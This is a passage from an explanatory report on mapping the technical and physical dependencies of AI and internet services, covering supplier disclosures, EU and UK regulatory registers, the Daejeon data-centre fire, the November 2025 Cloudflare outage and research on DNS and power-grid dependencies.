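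Financial filings help only incidentally, because US securities rules make companies disclose certain contracts to inform investors, not to help customers plan for outages. SpaceX argued to the regulator in June that it did not have to file its Anthropic agreements, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice and SpaceX could easily find other customers for the chips. That right to leave also makes the leases harder to map. After the first non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, either company could give notice, and Anthropic's work could be in different buildings three months later. A map should therefore include a date for rechecking each lease.

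### Tools built on other companies' models

Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code, also failed on 3 September, according to the OECD entry. Its users can choose between models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The most likely explanation is that Cursor lost access to some of those models, though a tool like this also has its own servers, which can fail.

The maker of an AI tool may send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or change suppliers when prices change, without users seeing any difference on screen. Ownership can also affect which models a tool uses. SpaceX has disclosed a merger agreement with Cursor, which would put the tool and one of its possible model suppliers under the same owner. That owner might then prefer its own models.

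The tool's maker can remove most of this uncertainty by recording which model and host handled each request, and by giving customers a list of backups in the order they are used. Customers can then check whether a backup runs in a different company's data centre or only has a different name. Without such a list, a hospital that buys AI scribes from two companies cannot tell whether both use the same model.

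### One open model, many hosts

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them so that anyone with suitable chips can do so. A company that says it uses Llama, a family of models released by Meta, has therefore not disclosed who runs the model or where. Some customers go through a broker that picks a host for each request according to price and availability, so the host may change from minute to minute.

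A model's name is not always a reliable guide to the product either. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints offering four Llama models with Meta's original files. The researchers ran the same prompts on both, collected several answers to each, and tested statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The answers from 11 endpoints differed from those of the original. This may happen, for example, because a host compresses a model to save money or sets it up differently.

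This test cannot locate a data centre, but it helps check which hosts a map should list as substitutes. A hospital might count ten hosts of one open model as ten possible replacements, even though some would write noticeably different notes and others might rent space in the same building. The remedy is to record the host as well as the model, fix the choice of host for important work, and try the backup on real tasks before relying on it. Open models still have an advantage, because a customer whose host fails can move to another or run the model itself, which is impossible with a model that only one company controls.

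### Contracts, status pages and secrecy

Companies use status pages to tell users whether a product works, and rarely name a supplier or location on them. During an outage in July 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a fix with a "downstream infrastructure provider". BTW Media reports that the incident affected 12 parts of OpenAI's API, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the provider or the location at the time of the report.

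Contracts often leave the same gap, as PointClickCare's terms do. A large customer can negotiate for more, such as a list of the regions and landlords behind the service, notice before they change, and a private report after each outage naming the region that failed. A small clinic usually has to accept the standard terms, so it may do better to have a supervisor, or a purchasing group that represents many clinics, ask on behalf of all of them.

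Suppliers have commercial and security reasons not to disclose which data centres run their services. Rivals could use a list of sites and capacities to work out a company's costs, or to outbid it for scarce chips. Security is a more serious concern after the strikes of 2026, because a list of which services run in which buildings could help an attacker.

A customer can learn much of what it needs to know without an address. Suppose every landlord gave each of its buildings a random code, and AI companies passed the codes on to their customers in confidence. The hospital could see that North and South both rely on building 4417, and so cannot fully back each other up, without knowing what city the building was in. All tenants of a building would have to use the same code, because if North and South each invented their own, the hospital could not match them. The codes would also not show whether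 two buildings were in the same area unless the landlord added a second code for the area.

### Use that nobody recorded

Even if suppliers disclosed everything, an institution would still miss the AI tools it doesn't know it uses. A receptionist may paste letters into a free chatbot to shorten them. A programmer may pay for a coding tool with a personal card. Software the institution bought years ago may gain an AI feature in a routine update, and staff may come to rely on it without anyone signing a new contract.

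Network logs can show traffic to well-known AI services, and expense claims can show subscriptions. Neither will show that a doctor uses a chatbot on a personal phone, or that a program has an AI feature whose traffic looks like the rest of the program's. Asking staff directly works better if they don't expect to be punished for their answers. It is useful to ask what they couldn't have finished on the morning of 3 September, because people who wouldn't describe a chatbot as part of their job may well remember the day it stopped working.

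## Collecting dependency records from organisations and their suppliers

Mapping dependencies with an organisation's cooperation also starts with asking staff what they rely on. The organisation lists its functions, interviews the people who run them and matches each function to the software behind it. Engineers then trace the calls that this software makes to other systems. Finally, someone reads the contracts and lists of subcontractors, and asks the suppliers about their own suppliers. All of these sources have gaps, and comparing them helps to find errors, because where two disagree, at least one is wrong.

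The work of collecting these records varies a lot between firms. In a Bank of England and FCA survey described in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of the total. Many firms could therefore interview everyone responsible for an AI system fairly quickly, though the survey counted only systems the firms knew they had.

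### Interviewing the people who run each function

Most people will call their own tools critical if asked, so it is better to have them describe their work. The manager of an outpatient clinic might describe the last consultation from start to finish, naming every screen, file and colleague involved, and then describe how it would have gone without the AI scribe. The second account shows what staff would do instead, how many people it would take and when the delay would start to harm patients. These answers are the basis for estimating how long an outage the clinic could tolerate.

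Interviews reveal what work a tool supports, which no technical record shows, but they are a poor way to trace how data moves between systems. For example, a healthcare manager may know that a tool's notes go into the patient record, but not that billing software reads them overnight. The interviewer should therefore ask who receives the results and interview those people too.

Errors tend to show up as disagreements between colleagues. A manager may say that doctors can always write notes by hand, while a doctor who joined last year has never done so at that hospital. At least one interview for each function should be with someone who does the work every day.

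### Matching functions to software

Most organisations keep an inventory of the software and machines they own or subscribe to. Comparing it with the interviews reveals tools that came up in interviews but are missing from the inventory, often because staff signed up for them on their own. It also reveals entries that nobody mentioned. These may be unused subscriptions or programs that run unnoticed in the background, such as one that renews the hospital's security certificates. Someone should check what such a program does before switching it off.

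An inventory also goes out of date, and it usually lists products rather than the connections between them. It may list the scribe and the patient record system without showing that one writes to the other.

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one list contains *n*₁ tools, the other contains *n*₂, and *m* tools appear on both, the estimated total is

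*n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Suppose interviews reveal 24 AI tools and a search of expense claims and network logs reveals 20, with 12 on both lists, making 32 different tools. The search found half of the tools that came up in interviews, so if it finds half of all tools, the total is 40 and about eight are still missing. This estimate assumes that appearing on one list makes a tool neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. Both methods will miss a chatbot that staff use on their own phones and prefer not to mention, so the true total is probably higher.

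### Tracing software calls

Call tracing follows a request from one program to the next. When a request arrives, tracing software attaches an identifier to it. Each program that handles the request includes the identifier in any calls it makes, and logs where each call went and how long it took. Engineers then collect the log entries with the same identifier and reconstruct the request's path.

Tracing requests finds connections that nobody remembered, but each company can usually trace only its own software. The hospital's trace ends where its request enters the scribe maker's API. The scribe maker can follow the request as far as the model API, and only the model's developer can follow it from there.

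Tracing can also miss rare calls, because companies often keep only a sample of traces to save money. Suppose a scribe handles a million requests a day, one in 100,000 of them goes to a backup model, and the company keeps 1% of traces. Ten requests a day use the backup, but on average the company keeps a trace of one only every ten days. A call the software makes once a year, such as a licence check, may never appear.

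Some dependencies involve no calls. Madabhushi, Kurup and colleagues (2026), in *From Load Tests to Live Streams*, came across an example at Amazon Prime Video, where they work. Prime Video runs on more than 200 small programs, called microservices, that call each other. For each minute, the researchers drew a graph of these calls, weighting each connection by its requests per second. They trained a model to summarise each service's place in the graph as 16 numbers. The model flagged a service when its numbers in a load test differed enough from those during real events, such as live football.

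The researchers compared the flags with Amazon's reports on three incidents. In two, the model flagged every service named in the report, three minutes before the first alarm. It missed the third, in which a new feature in one service unexpectedly affected an unrelated service outside the call path, and customers could not play videos. The researchers think the model missed it because it covers only a service's close neighbours in the graph. A map drawn from the same calls would probably have missed the connection too. The researchers do not explain what linked the two services, but shared settings, a shared database or a shared machine could have this effect.

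Three incidents at one company can't show how common such links are, but the study does suggest two precautions. Engineers should trace real peaks as well as load tests, because traffic in the tests differed from real traffic and one of the other incidents came from a bug that was active only during live broadcasts. They should also keep talking to the people who run the software. When one service's pattern changed and stayed changed, the contact person for that service explained that a new version of its code had altered the traffic.

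After an outage, engineers can check whether the map shows a path from the original fault to every service that failed. If a service has no such path, the map should show a link with an unknown cause until someone finds out what connected the service to the fault.

### Reading contracts and lists of subcontractors

In the survey of UK financial firms that Wraight describes, 81% of respondents relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances for what they knew about AI systems from outside suppliers. Only 24% said they knew those systems in depth, compared with 77% for their firm's own AI systems.

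Contracts are the best source for logical dependencies. The relevant terms are the supplier's right to change subcontractors, the notice it must give, any right to favour other customers when chips are scarce, and the conditions for ending the agreement. An availability guarantee does not show that the supplier has a second building. A guarantee of 99.9% a month allows about 43 minutes of downtime, and the remedy for missing it is often a discount on the next bill.

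Many suppliers, including OpenAI, publish lists of sub-processors. They compile these lists for data protection purposes, so a landlord that provides only space, power and cooling may not appear. A list may also cover every company the supplier is allowed to use, including some that never handle a particular customer's requests.

Comparing the list with a trace will expose some mistakes, such as when requests reach a company that isn't listed. Mistakes can also come from company names. One supplier may list a cloud company's Irish subsidiary and another its American parent, so a reader who matches only names will miss that both suppliers rely on the same group.

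### Questions to put to an AI supplier

The remaining gaps have to go to the supplier. A hospital or bank could ask:

1. Which models handle our requests, which companies host them, and which would you use as backups, in what order?
2. In which regions and buildings do these models run? A code for each building is enough, if the landlord gives all its tenants the same one.
3. What else has to work before we can use the service, such as sign-in, licence checks and content filters, and where does each of these run?
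4. If you lost the main building at our busiest time, how much of our demand could you still serve, how soon, and which customers would come first?
5. Where do you keep copies of our data and of the model files, and how old could the copies be?
6. When did you last move live traffic to the backup, and what went wrong?
7. Which of these answers have you checked with your own suppliers, and which are assumptions?
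8. How will you tell us about changes, and how would you reach us if your own systems were down?

The third question is the one that matters for the invented provider South. If the hospital asks South where its service runs, a salesperson may honestly answer "data centre B", because the model runs there. A separate question about sign-in should reveal the link to data centre A, but only if the person answering knows the sign-in system. The hospital should also ask which engineer supplied each answer, and request evidence for the important ones, such as a log entry or a failover test report.

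Suppliers will refuse some questions and not know the answers to others. The hospital should record these gaps instead of leaving them off the map. Its record might look like this:

| Service | What it relies on | Evidence | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note tool | North's model API | Call trace | 12 November |
| North's model API | Data centre A | Written answer from an engineer | 20 November |
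| Backup for the note tool | South's model API | Contract, not yet tried | 3 November |
| South's model API | Data centre B | Sales brochure | 3 November |
| South's sign-in system | Unknown | No answer yet | 20 November |

The hospital can use the last two rows to decide where to look next. The evidence column lets it give more weight to an entry based on a trace than to one based on a sales brochure.

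### The EU's register of information

Financial firms in the European Union already keep many of these records in the register that DORA requires. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register's format, a group of tables linked by contract numbers, company identifiers, function codes and service types. A supervisor can start with a bank's payment function and trace it to a contract, a supplier and that supplier's subcontractors.

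| Part of the register | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Functions | Name, whether the firm considers the function critical or important, target recovery time in hours |
| Contracts | Start and end dates, annual cost, notice periods |
| Suppliers | Legal name, identifier, country of headquarters, ultimate parent company |
| Supply chain | Each company's position in the chain, and which company it supplies |
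| Location | Countries that provide the service, store the data and process it |
| Replacement | Difficulty of replacing the supplier, whether there is an exit plan or an alternative, date of the last audit |

Suppliers and subcontractors that are legal persons need an official code, and the register also lists each one's ultimate parent. A supervisor can therefore combine the registers of many banks without having to match company names, and can find a company that several of the banks unknowingly rely on.

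The register can follow a supply chain to any depth, with a direct supplier at rank 1, its subcontractor at rank 2, and so on. For example, a bank's fraud checks might involve a tool maker at rank 1, a model developer at rank 2, a cloud company at rank 3 and a data centre owner at rank 4. But firms generally have to list subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions, and only if a disruption at the subcontractor would impair the service's security or continuity. If the bank decides that its fraud checks are neither critical nor important, the record can stop at the tool maker. The bank also cannot list a data centre owner that its suppliers have not told it about.

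The register records location in much less detail, giving only a two-letter country code, with a separate row for each country if there are several. Suppose the combined registers show that ten banks rely on the same landlord in Ireland, where it owns four buildings. The loss of one building could affect all ten banks or none. Firms may add information in any format, so a bank could include building codes, but these would help a supervisor only if other banks used the same ones.

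Two further gaps affect AI in particular. The register sorts services into 19 types, including data analysis and several kinds of cloud service, but has no type for AI models. One bank might record a model API as data analysis and another might record it as a cloud service, so a supervisor who wants to find AI suppliers has to search by company. A firm must also state whether it has identified an alternative supplier, but naming the alternative is optional. Without the name, nobody can check whether the main supplier and its replacement use the same landlord.

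Supervisors can find some errors by comparing registers. If two banks buy the same service from one supplier but list different subcontractors, either the supplier serves them differently or one of the records is wrong.

### The EU's list of critical providers

The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to decide which technology companies to oversee directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list on 18 November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the list has 19 companies and names eight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Orange. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), the list also covers data-centre and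 network operators, so the authorities can question some of the companies at the bottom of the supply chain.

The 2025 list does not separately list any company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks that use those companies' models through a large cloud company would normally record the cloud company as the direct supplier and the developer, if at all, as a subcontractor. The authorities repeat the process every year, so a newer list may be available.

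### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, a critical third party is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates these suppliers, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named the first four, with effect from 13 July 2026: the UK or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle.

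The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee companies designated as critical third parties. The regulators can gather information, assess how well these companies would cope with disruption, and make rules for them. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), designated companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Tech Monitor adds that they must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers and making contingency plans, so they still need their own dependency maps.

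On 17 November 2026 the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3, which handles payments, says it runs its services on several clouds at once. A map should show those clouds as alternatives, because losing one should not stop Form3.

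None of the nine is a standalone AI developer. A committee of MPs had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the committee had criticised the Treasury for not committing to that deadline. By early December, the Treasury had designated large cloud companies but no company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

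Some AI services may still fall under the regime, since Microsoft, Google and AWS all sell access to models through their clouds. But oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic, so a designated company's model API is not automatically included. This gap is growing, as third-party AI made up 53% of the systems that firms rated most important in the Bank of England and FCA survey, up from 35% in 2024.

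Regulators are still consulting on who should pay for the regime, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). UK and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight because the same companies often serve both markets, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026).

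### The fire at South Korea's government data centre

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a data centre in Daejeon that South Korea's government owned and ran. The government took 13 days to establish how many of its systems had stopped, even though it did not need to get information from an outside landlord.

The fire began when a battery exploded during replacement work on the backup power supply. The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems* gives the government's first count of 647 affected systems. The fire directly damaged 96, and staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution.

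On 9 October the interior minister, Yoon Hojung, raised the number of affected systems from 647 to 709. The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* quotes him as saying that officials could confirm the number only after restoring N-TOPS, the data centre's internal management system. (The article misprints the earlier figure as 674.) The first count had missed 62 systems, about 9% of the total. Officials' lists may have omitted some of them, or single entries may have turned out to contain several systems.

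The fire took down the inventory along with the systems it listed. An organisation can avoid this by keeping a recent copy of its map in another building, in a form that staff can open without the usual sign-in system.

Government counts, with the last as reported in w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), show how slowly services returned:

| Date in October 2025 | Days after the fire | Systems restored | Share of 709 |
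|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 13 | 193 | 27% |
| 13 | 17 | 260 | 37% |
| 17 | 21 | 357 | 50% |
| 23 | 27 | 450 | 63% |

Fire damage explains only part of the delay. Staff had shut down 551 systems as a precaution, and at least 194 of these were still down three weeks later, since staff had restored only 357 systems in total. The Asia Business Daily reports that one reason was that many systems elsewhere in the building were connected to the worst-damaged room. A list of systems by room would have shown which equipment burned, but predicting the delay also required a record of how systems were connected across rooms.

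The government grades its systems by factors such as number of users and effect on work, and it gave priority to the most important ones. The Asia Business Daily reports that ten top-grade systems were still down on 13 October, including the public petition service and part of the disaster-management portal. By 17 October, the government had restored 78% of top-grade systems and 41% of lowest-grade ones, according to the newspaper's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*.

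Only 28 of the original 647 systems (4.3%) had backup servers for use after a disaster, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The article also casts doubt on a claim that more than 60% of systems had daily backups. That doubt is a reason to ask for recovery test results when an inventory lists a system as "backed up".

The amount of data lost is harder to establish. Korean newspapers reported that the fire destroyed G-Drive, a store of civil servants' files that held about 858 terabytes and had no outside backup. w.media reports that the government had recovered more than 60% of the lost data by 23 October. But 450 of 709 systems is 63%, so this figure may refer to systems rather than data. A system can return to service with some of its files missing, so a map should record system recovery and data recovery separately.

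Some agencies found substitutes. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency lost its system for reporting infectious diseases until 28 October. It took the most urgent reports through its telephone hotline, and within a day it had set up online forms for less urgent ones, using services from Naver and Google. The forms captured 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the official records that health centres uploaded afterwards. For a month, the agency depended on two companies that would not have appeared on a map drawn before the fire. An interviewer who asks staff what they would use in an outage should also trace the suppliers of any substitute they name.

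## Mapping dependencies from public data

A hospital whose suppliers won't say where their services run can work out part of this itself. To use a service, the hospital's software has to look up the service's address, open a connection and wait for a reply. Anyone on the internet can repeat these steps and record the results, and researchers have mapped the suppliers of tens of thousands of websites this way without asking the owners. The method is good at identifying the companies at the front of a service, though poor at identifying the data centres behind them.

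### Domain-name records

When a program looks up a service's name in DNS, the internet's address directory, the answer comes from the service's authoritative name servers, which hold the official records for that name. These records often redirect the lookup to another company before it reaches an address. *The Internet Runs on Names* (Huston and Zhang, 2026) traces the chain of records for the website of ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. The first record leads to Akamai, which runs a content delivery network (CDN), a large set of servers that answer users from nearby. A second record leads to a particular group of Akamai's servers, and a third gives an address.

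The first record is the same for everyone and reflects a lasting business decision, so a mapmaker can be confident that ABC uses Akamai. The address shows only which server Akamai chose for one user at one moment, because it depends on where the query came from and expires after eight seconds. To see more of the servers, the mapmaker has to send queries from several countries, using a local DNS service in each, because a CDN usually infers a user's location from the DNS service that forwards the query.

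Companies often use different domain names for their website, model API and sign-in page, so each is worth looking up. Suppose the hospital does this for the invented provider South and finds that the website and API both lead to a CDN, but the sign-in name leads straight to an address in the region that contains data centre A. South's salesperson had mentioned only data centre B. The hospital has found a hidden dependency in a few minutes, but only because South had not also put its sign-in system behind a CDN.

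DNS records do not show which suppliers a CDN itself relies on, such as the outside storage provider whose outage disrupted Cloudflare in June 2025. Huston and Zhang note that nobody has measured how often two CDNs share such a supplier.

### Address ranges and routes

Large cloud providers publish lists of the internet addresses they use, mainly so customers can set up firewalls. AWS, Google and Microsoft label many of these ranges with a region. Finding a service's address on one of these lists identifies the provider and often the region. For other addresses, public registers name the organisation that holds the range, but the registered country may not be where the machines are.

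A single address can also refer to hundreds of buildings. With a technique called anycast, a company announces the same address from many sites, and the network sends each user's traffic to one of them, usually nearby.

Routes show how an address connects to the rest of the internet. The internet consists of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Public collectors record these announcements, so a mapmaker can see which network carries a service's traffic and whether two services rely on the same one. The traceroute tool lists the routers between the mapmaker and an address, and some router names include a city.

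Outsiders can trace a user's connection only as far as the server that accepts it. When an AI service sits behind a CDN, the CDN accepts the connection, reads the request and, if it needs to, opens a second connection to the service's own servers. Outsiders cannot follow that second connection, so two AI services behind the same CDN can look identical even if their models run on different continents.

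### Response times

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds has made a return journey, so it cannot have come from further away than

*d* = 100*t* km.

Short response times therefore locate a machine quite well, but it may be the wrong machine. During a Cloudflare outage in November 2025, the social network X temporarily stopped sending its traffic through Cloudflare. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) shows that the response time from Tokyo rose from 1.2 milliseconds before the switch to 112 milliseconds after it. The shorter time puts the machine within 120 km of Tokyo, but that machine was Cloudflare's, and X's own servers were much further away. The longer time is less informative, because it is consistent with any distance up to 11,200 km.

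Timing the model's answer instead of the connection doesn't fully solve this. The answer has to come from the chips, but its timing also includes waiting for a chip and doing the calculation. *WANSpec* (2026) measured how long Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, took to begin its answers in six AWS regions. The researchers sent requests from seven regions, 40 times every 15 minutes for three days. Answers came fastest when the request started in the same region as the model, but delays in one European region sometimes rose sharply. After also timing the network connections, the researchers concluded that queues for the model probably mattered more than distance in these cases.

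They knew where the model was because they had chosen the region. Someone inferring the region from the delay could have mistaken a busy site nearby for an idle one overseas. *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (Jang and Morabito, 2025) makes a similar inference. It reports network delays of about 48 milliseconds to hundreds for ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity, depending on the service and the user's location, and links the long delays to hosting in central locations such as the United States. This may well be right, but delays alone can't establish it, because slow routes and distant entry points would have the same effect.

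### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Requests to those sites pass through its servers first. Cloudflare (2025) explains why many of these servers failed together on 18 November 2025. Every few minutes, the company sends all of them a file that helps to distinguish people from automated visitors. That day, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, taking it from about 60 entries to more than the 200 that the software could accept. The software crashed, and users began to see errors soon after 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last affected systems recovered at 17:06.

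The outage also affected ChatGPT's website. OpenAI (2025) reports that some users could not open it for about three hours, while the mobile apps, API traffic and the systems behind them kept working normally. A monitoring tool that loaded ChatGPT's home page would have recorded a serious outage, while a hospital tool that called OpenAI's API would have kept working. A map that treated "ChatGPT" as one service would have been wrong about one of the two.

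OpenAI blamed one of its "third-party service providers" without naming it, but outsiders could infer that it was Cloudflare. OpenAI's errors began and ended at almost the same times as Cloudflare's, and ThousandEyes, which tests services from many locations, saw failures at OpenAI while network paths to Cloudflare's servers remained clear. The evidence is much stronger than for the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026, because this failure was in the layer that outsiders can see.

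Even so, a list of Cloudflare's customers would have been a poor guide to who lost service. Customers on the newest version of its software got errors. On the older version, Cloudflare scored every visitor as an obvious bot, which blocked real people only on sites that used the scores to keep bots out. DNS records did not distinguish these groups of customers, though ThousandEyes could sometimes tell from a page's content that the site used the bot checks.

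The outage also briefly exposed some of the servers behind Cloudflare. At about 11:48, customers began changing their DNS records to send users straight to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw one service's traffic move from Cloudflare's network to Microsoft's. Some customers moved back within hours, and others waited more than a day. Anyone who regularly saves DNS records can check them for such changes after an outage, but the new addresses may belong to standby servers that the customer doesn't normally use.

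Most customers who weren't already signed in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't make the switch, because the panel used one of the company's own failed products to check that the person signing in was human. Axios' *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites* lists Downdetector, a site where people check whether other sites are down, among those that failed. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran entirely outside Cloudflare's network. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the company's engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare has since completed work that it says would have prevented this outage and another on 5 December 2025, but the websites still depend on it.

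### Counting indirect dependencies

An outage in October 2016 led to the study that set the pattern for this kind of mapping. Attackers overwhelmed Dyn, which ran name servers for sites including Twitter and Spotify. Pinterest also became unreachable because it used the CDN Fastly, which relied on Dyn. To find out how common such links were, Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, examined the DNS providers, CDNs and certificate authorities used by the 100,000 most popular websites. A certificate authority issues the digital certificates that prove a website's identity, and runs servers that browsers can use to check whether a certificate is still valid.

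In their terms, Pinterest had a direct dependency on Fastly and an indirect one on Dyn. A dependency is critical if the website or supplier has no second provider for the same job. The researchers then calculated each provider's impact, the number of websites that critically depend on it, directly or through others. If *W*(*p*) is the set of websites that critically depend on provider *p* directly, and *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the suppliers that critically depend on *p*, the full set is

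*F*(*p*) = *W*(*p*) ∪ *F*(*k*₁) ∪ *F*(*k*₂) ∪ …

The impact is the number of websites in *F*(*p*). The union sign ∪ means that a website connected to *p* in two ways counts only once. For example, if 80 websites critically depend on a DNS provider directly and 50 depend on it through a CDN, with 20 in both groups, the provider's impact is 110.

This definition misses an important case, a website that uses two CDNs which both rely on the same DNS provider. Neither CDN is critical, so the website is not counted in the DNS provider's impact, yet losing that provider would stop both CDNs. The hospital is in this position with North and South. The researchers' other measure, concentration, includes such a website because it counts all dependent websites, whether or not they have a backup, so a mapmaker should calculate both measures.

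The researchers also needed to tell outside suppliers from a website's own systems. Names alone were not enough, because YouTube's name servers, for example, have Google names even though both belong to the same company. The researchers therefore combined the names with information from certificates and administrative records. When they checked 100 websites by hand, their method for name servers had classified all of them correctly, while administrative records alone were right for 56%. A perfect score on 100 cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They left 18% of the websites out of the DNS analysis because they could not classify all of those websites' name servers.

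They found that 89% of the websites critically depended on at least one outside provider. Indirect dependencies made some providers far more important than their own customer lists suggested:

| Provider | Websites critically dependent, direct links only | With links through certificate authorities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three largest DNS providers | 40% | 72% |
| Three largest CDNs | 18% | 56% |
| DNSMadeEasy, a DNS provider | 1% | 25% |

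DNSMadeEasy's share grew 25-fold because it served DigiCert, the largest certificate authority. But these figures probably overstate how many websites would go down, because most browsers load a page even if they can't reach the server that checks its certificate. A wrong response from that server can do more damage than no response. In 2016 the certificate authority GlobalSign mistakenly marked valid certificates as revoked, and because browsers stored that response, some sites had problems for more than a week. A map of critical links therefore still needs the grades of reliance, and a separate scenario for wrong responses.

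Few websites reduced their dependence on outside DNS providers after the attack on Dyn. Between 2016 and 2020, the share that critically depended on one rose by 4.7 percentage points, although it fell slightly among the 100 most popular sites. The researchers also found that 46% of 200 leading US hospitals had websites that relied on one outside DNS provider with no backup. The hospitals' clinical systems may use other suppliers.

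Kashaf and colleagues measured only home pages, all from one place on the US East Coast. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) later extended the approach to many countries and examined whether wealth, language and trading partners explained the differences between them. Covering more countries still does not reveal the physical layer. Kashaf and colleagues did not measure hosting, routing or capacity, because companies keep that information private.

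### Government domain names

A more recent study comes closer to identifying the buildings, though only for name servers. In *Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services*, Septiadi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 7,307 online government services in Australia, Brazil, France, Indonesia, the UK and the US, using data collected in November 2025. They combined DNS records with public registers of IP addresses and a commercial database of anycast addresses to find each name server's hosting organisation and network, and whether the server was inside the country.

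A count of services alone would not have shown how many shared the same infrastructure. Brazil's 41 listed services were under only two parent domains, each with its own set of name servers, while Australia's 790 were under 273 parent domains. A fault in one of Brazil's two sets of name servers could make many services unreachable at once, even if their websites were in different data centres.

The researchers scored 18 features of each domain from one to five, including where its servers were, whether they had backups, and how well it protected its records from tampering. Australia and the UK relied heavily on foreign cloud companies. France and Indonesia scored well on location because they hosted locally, but less well on configuration and security. The United States scored well overall, though some of its main name servers were exposed to the public internet and some domains had too little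 network redundancy.

How a government scores location depends on what it fears. Septiadi and colleagues treat local hosting as safer, partly because it reduces exposure to political disputes with other countries. A government that fears missile strikes on its territory might want at least one name server abroad. That government could use the same data with different scores, but it would also need more precise locations, because the study records only whether a server is inside the country, not whether two servers share a building.

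### Linking buildings to substations

Some internet facilities publish their locations, so researchers can map which buildings they depend on. Internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, list the buildings they use in PeeringDB, a public registry. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, used it to find 552 buildings in continental and Nordic Europe that host 275 exchanges. Of these buildings, 255 host more than one exchange, so exchanges that appear independent in routing data may share a power supply.

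The researchers took their data on the electricity grid from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Its single label for substations covers everything from street-corner boxes to major switching yards. The researchers kept substations with a recorded voltage of at least 110 kilovolts. They also kept those with no recorded voltage if they had a name and a high-voltage line passed close by. They then merged objects within 300 metres of each other, because volunteers often draw one substation in several pieces. This left 20,085 substations.

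Grid operators rarely publish which substation supplies a building. The researchers therefore linked each building to its three nearest substations within 15 km as probable suppliers. They tested the map against operators' records where they could:

| Test | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of 360 registered Dutch substations on the map | 98.1% | 15.0% |
| Share of Dutch substations on the map that match a registered one | 86.2% | 13.0% |
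| Share of 930 registered French substations on the map | 96.7% | not applicable |
| Share of 61 Dutch buildings whose published supplier is among the three nearest substations | 95.1% | 25.7% |

The chance figures matter because the Netherlands has so many substations that even a bad map would often have one in roughly the right place. For the second-to-last test, the researchers matched by official code instead of by distance, which rules out chance matches.

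The results for substations somewhat overstate accuracy, because Shreedhar and colleagues adjusted their rules using the same Dutch and French records, and OpenStreetMap's volunteers had access to data from both operators. OpenStreetMap is probably worse in countries with fewer volunteers and less open data. In one country, it contained only about half as many large substations as a separate reference model.

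The last test matters most because it checks which substation supplies each building, which nobody publishes. The nearest substation was the main supplier for 64% of the buildings, so selecting the three nearest makes it considerably more likely that the true supplier is included. That method missed three buildings, all in one dense urban area, where the true supplier was the fourth or fifth nearest. The test did not cover backup suppliers or buildings outside the Netherlands.

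To handle this uncertainty, the method counts a building as without power only if all three of its probable suppliers fail. If the true supplier is among the three, the method may miss buildings that lost power, but it won't count any that still have it. Other mapmakers could do the same when a link is uncertain, keeping several candidates and calculating the result under cautious and pessimistic assumptions instead of treating one candidate as fact.

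### Direct loss and loss after the grid splits

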